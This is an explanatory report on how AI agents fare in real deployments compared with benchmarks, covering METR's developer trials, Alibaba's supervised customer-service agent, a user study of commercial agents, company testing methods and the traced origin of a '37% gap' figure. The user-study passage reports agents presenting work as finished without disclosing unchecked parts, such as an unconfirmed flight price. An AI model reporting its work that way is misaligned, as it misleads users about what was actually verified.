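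METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had data from 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these estimates:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

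Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither group's result alone establishes that AI saved time. The change from +19% to −18% is a little over two standard errors if the two estimates are independent, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it. However, the ten participants who returned may differ from the six who didn't.

METR considers the new figures unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder too. Some participants ran several agents at once or did other work while they waited, so they had difficulty saying how long each task had taken.

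When developers keep tasks out of a trial, the trial can miss most of the benefit of AI. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would save half the time on four of them and 5% on the other six, for an overall saving of 23%. If the developer keeps the first four out of the trial, it measures a saving of 5%. METR therefore thinks the true saving was probably larger than its estimates, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much larger. *METR's developer productivity research (2026)* corrects posts that had presented the 18% as an established productivity gain.

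The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. The participant also found that the models had become much more capable by the time the results came out a few months later.

METR is considering assigning each developer to work either always with AI or always without it. Developers could then no longer withhold individual tasks from the trial, but keen users of AI would be even less likely to join, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect. Giving everyone the same tasks would also prevent developers from choosing which tasks to include, but it would bring back the artificial tasks that the trial was meant to avoid.

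### A customer-service agent at Alibaba

The developers in METR's trials decided when to use AI. In a much larger trial at Alibaba, an agent talked directly to customers while people supervised it. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 680,676 chats handled by 647 customer-service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site, in August 2024.

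Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of the workers to supervise the agent and left the other 345 to work as before. The agent took on only standardised requests, which were fewer than 10% of all chats. Supervisors watched these chats and answered all the others themselves. They could take over from the agent at any time, and a monitoring program alerted them when it detected a problem.

Chats became shorter on average, and the share of customers who came back with the same problem within seven days hardly changed. But customers gave substantially lower ratings to the kind of chats the agent handled. A grader like τ-bench's could have missed this. Customers rated only 17% of chats, but the rate was about the same in both groups, so missing ratings probably don't explain the difference.

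Supervisors could usually rescue a chat when the agent faced a problem it couldn't handle. They did less well when the program called them in because the customer was already frustrated, and they sent fewer messages in those chats. Wang and colleagues conclude that people should take over earlier. The trial gives weaker evidence for this than for the agent's overall effect, because the researchers did not randomize when supervisors took over. Chats with frustrated customers might have gone badly no matter when a person stepped in.

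The agent also improved chats it did not handle, because the workers supervising it had more time for their other customers and switched away from them less often. Across all chats, service was faster and quality was about the same. The researchers could detect the effect on the other chats because Alibaba had randomised workers. If it had randomised chats, the same workers would have handled both groups, and their extra attention would have improved the comparison chats too.

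*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a separate trial at Alibaba in which AI assisted human workers instead of replacing them in the chat. The assistance improved the interaction but did not resolve more of the customers' problems. The quality of the conversation and its outcome differed here too, but in the opposite direction from the other trial.

### Ordinary users with commercial agents

Unlike Alibaba's supervisors, who did this work professionally, the 31 participants in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) were new to agents, though they often used chatbots. Each did two tasks with either Operator, which had scored 61.3% on Online-Mind2Web, or Manus, a general-purpose agent that can also control a computer. They had 20 minutes per task and described their thoughts aloud as they worked.

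The three possible tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and finding the best way to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. None has a single correct answer, so most benchmark developers would have rejected them. Unlike the participants who played customers in τ-bench, these users picked their own destination or subject and could judge the result by their own taste.

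Most participants managed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be simple, and the agents generally impressed them. But they had difficulty working with the agents. They often misjudged what the agents could do, and had to trust them before they had a reason to. The agents reported too much of what they were doing and didn't adapt to how closely each person wanted to be involved. They were also poor at recognising the limits of their own work. For instance, an agent might present a holiday plan without mentioning that it never confirmed the flight price, leaving the user to discover this.

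These problems don't lower a benchmark score if the final result is acceptable, but they could affect whether someone uses the agent again, or checks its work so closely that it saves no time. The study had 31 participants and no comparison group working without an agent, so it can show that such problems occur but not how common they are or whether the agents were worth using. The participants' inexperience probably contributed to some of the problems, and people who use an agent every day may learn to avoid them.

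### How companies test agents in use

Companies can test an agent on their own requests in several ways. In a shadow run, the agent receives copies of real requests while staff or existing software does the work, and nobody acts on the agent's output. In a staged release, the company first gives the agent to employees or a small share of customers. An A/B test randomly assigns customers or workers to one of two versions of the service, as Alibaba's trial did. Reviewers can also read the logs of agents already in use.

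| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Unfamiliar requests, and answers that differ from the staff's | How customers would have replied to the agent |
| Staged release | Serious or frequent failures, while few people meet them | Rare failures, and problems only later users have |
| A/B test | The agent's effect on anything the company measures | Small effects when there are few requests, and delayed harm |
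| Log review | How a failure happened, step by step | Mistakes that look normal in the log |

A shadow run is safe, but it works best for single decisions. If the agent asks the customer a question that the human worker didn't ask, there is no reply to give it, just as with a replayed recording. The company then has to end the run there or simulate the rest. The company also can't count every disagreement between the agent and the staff as the agent's mistake, since the staff may have been wrong.

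The teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* often released agents to employees first, because mistakes there did less harm and experts were close by. But employees know the company's terms and procedures, so they may make clearer requests than customers do. A small release can also take a long time to reveal a rare failure. If the agent gets 1% of 10,000 daily requests, it handles 1,000 in ten days. A failure that affects one request in 1,000 has only a 63% chance of appearing in that time.

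A/B tests are the best way to learn whether the agent caused a change, because the two groups face the same season, prices and website. But a company needs about 6,000 requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 80% to 82%. Taobao can collect that many in less than a day, while a firm with 50 requests a day would need eight months and would probably have changed the model by then.

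Reading logs can show why an A/B test turned out as it did. Some teams have a model judge rate every response, send responses to experts when the judge's confidence is low, and have people check a random sample of the rest. The random sample can catch cases where the judge is confident but wrong. Lorica reports that the ride-hailing company Lyft similarly combines records of its agents' behaviour with offline tests and automated assessments. Reviewers can still miss drift, because it leaves no error in the log.

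Companies seldom publish the results of testing agents in use. Logs contain customers' private data, and a test can reveal how a company's systems work or how often they fail. Pan and colleagues had to promise their interviewees confidentiality and publish the cases without names. Companies also gain little from publishing a failed test, while a successful one is good advertising. Lorica warns that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves. In one, an agent at the equipment maker Trane Technologies cut a 20-minute diagnosis to about 20 seconds, but on an internal benchmark rather than in technicians' daily work.

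Even when a company publishes an A/B test of an agent, it rarely reports the agent's benchmark score. Alibaba's trial shows the effect on customers' ratings, but not whether any benchmark had predicted it.

### When agents do more than their scores suggest

Agents in real use have also completed jobs that would have seemed out of reach, judging by their benchmark scores. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. Its developer, Jarred Sumner, reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that in 2026 Claude ported about 535,000 lines of Bun's code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, supervised by one engineer. At the time, the best agents still failed around half of the long assignments in tests such as Agents' Last Exam.

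The port averaged nearly 49,000 lines a day. One engineer can't read that much code carefully, so supervision must have meant directing the work and checking whether the program behaved correctly. A port suits this kind of supervision because the old program defines what the new one should do. Anyone can run both and compare the results, and if they differ, the agent can try again without harming a customer.

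Retries help a lot when someone can recognise a success. An agent that succeeds half the time, independently on each attempt, has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 12.5% chance of succeeding all three times (pass^3). The check has to be accurate. If it accepts every good result but also 10% of bad ones, about 9% of the accepted results will be bad. Retries also don't help with tasks that the agent always fails, and they can't undo a mistake such as a refund sent to the wrong person.

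An experiment in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) shows how much even simple supervision could add. The researchers had OpenAI's Codex 5.2 write 20 separate programs for a 2016 statistics competition, with nobody correcting the results. Three programs didn't run, and five made very large errors, two of them by more than 100 billion standard deviations. Eight did about as well as the middling human entries. The researchers rightly conclude that the model was unreliable when it worked alone. But an analyst who discarded the crashes and the absurd results would have kept 12 programs, raising the share of respectable ones from 40% to 67% with the same model. The other four bad programs would have been harder to find because their errors were less obvious.

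People can also finish agents' work that a benchmark would mark as failed. Becker and colleagues report early evidence that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change in the projects studied, but left out documentation or important tests. A strict grader would give this incomplete work no credit. A developer might add the missing parts faster than they could write the whole change, or might find that checking the agent's code takes longer than writing it.

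The choice of task probably matters at least as much. Alibaba gave its agent less than a tenth of the chats. Developers in METR's second trial used AI for the tasks where they expected it to save the most time, and one described avoiding tasks in the trial that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of one fifth of a company's requests and on 40% of the rest. It would score 51% on a representative test, but a company that gave it only the first group would see 95%. The company would need to recognise those requests in advance, and its staff would still have to handle the other four fifths.

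Success stories have the same bias as the survey of deployed agents. A developer whose port fails after three days is much less likely to write about it, so the Bun port shows that such a job is possible but doesn't show how often one would succeed.

### Where the "37% gap" comes from

Many articles state that agents perform 37% worse in production than on benchmarks. Nobody appears to have measured this.

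*From Lab to Liability*, by the company Prefactor, credits the figure to an analysis by Kili Technology, which sells evaluation services. Kili Technology's *Agentic AI Benchmarks Guide* attributes the figure to "aggregated enterprise deployment data". Firstsource's *The benchmark is the demo. Production is the test* traces it to a November 2025 paper that supposedly drew on production data from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AI Accelerator Institute also presents the gap as a finding of late-2025 research.

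That paper, *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025), proposes scoring agents on cost, speed, security and reliability as well as success. Mehta didn't measure a gap between the laboratory and production either, but cited a 2024 AWS paper for it.

The AWS paper *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration*, by Shu, Das and colleagues (2024), compares a team of agents, in which a supervisor assigns work to specialists, with a single agent that has all the tools. Both ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests covered 30 scenarios in each of three fields, and language models simulated the users and tools and judged the results. The paper contains no production results.

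| Field | Team of agents | Single agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Mortgages | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Software | 90% | 53% | 37 points |

Shu and colleagues describe the single agent's results as a drop of "up to 37%". This is almost certainly the source of the number, since Mehta cites the same paper's 90% and 53–60% in the sentence that mentions the gap. The 37% is the largest of three differences between two designs in the same simulated test, and equals 11 scenarios out of 30. It is measured in percentage points, and the relative fall from 90% would be 41%.

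In the same passage, Kili Technology presents another laboratory result as deployment data, a fall in accuracy from 60% on one run to 25% over eight. Those figures come from τ-bench's test of gpt-4o in the fictional shop. Mehta's paper similarly claims that the new score predicts "production success" with a correlation of 0.83, but it relies on fifteen experts' ratings of how ready the agents seemed for deployment. No one tracked how the agents performed in real use.

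The real difference could be larger or smaller than 37 points, and a supervised agent given well-chosen tasks could even do better at work than on the benchmark. To measure the difference, a company would have to run the same agent on a benchmark and at work during the same period, and grade both by the same standard. It would also have to report the results with and without human help, because a person who corrects the agent's mistakes can raise its success rate at work above what it could achieve alone.
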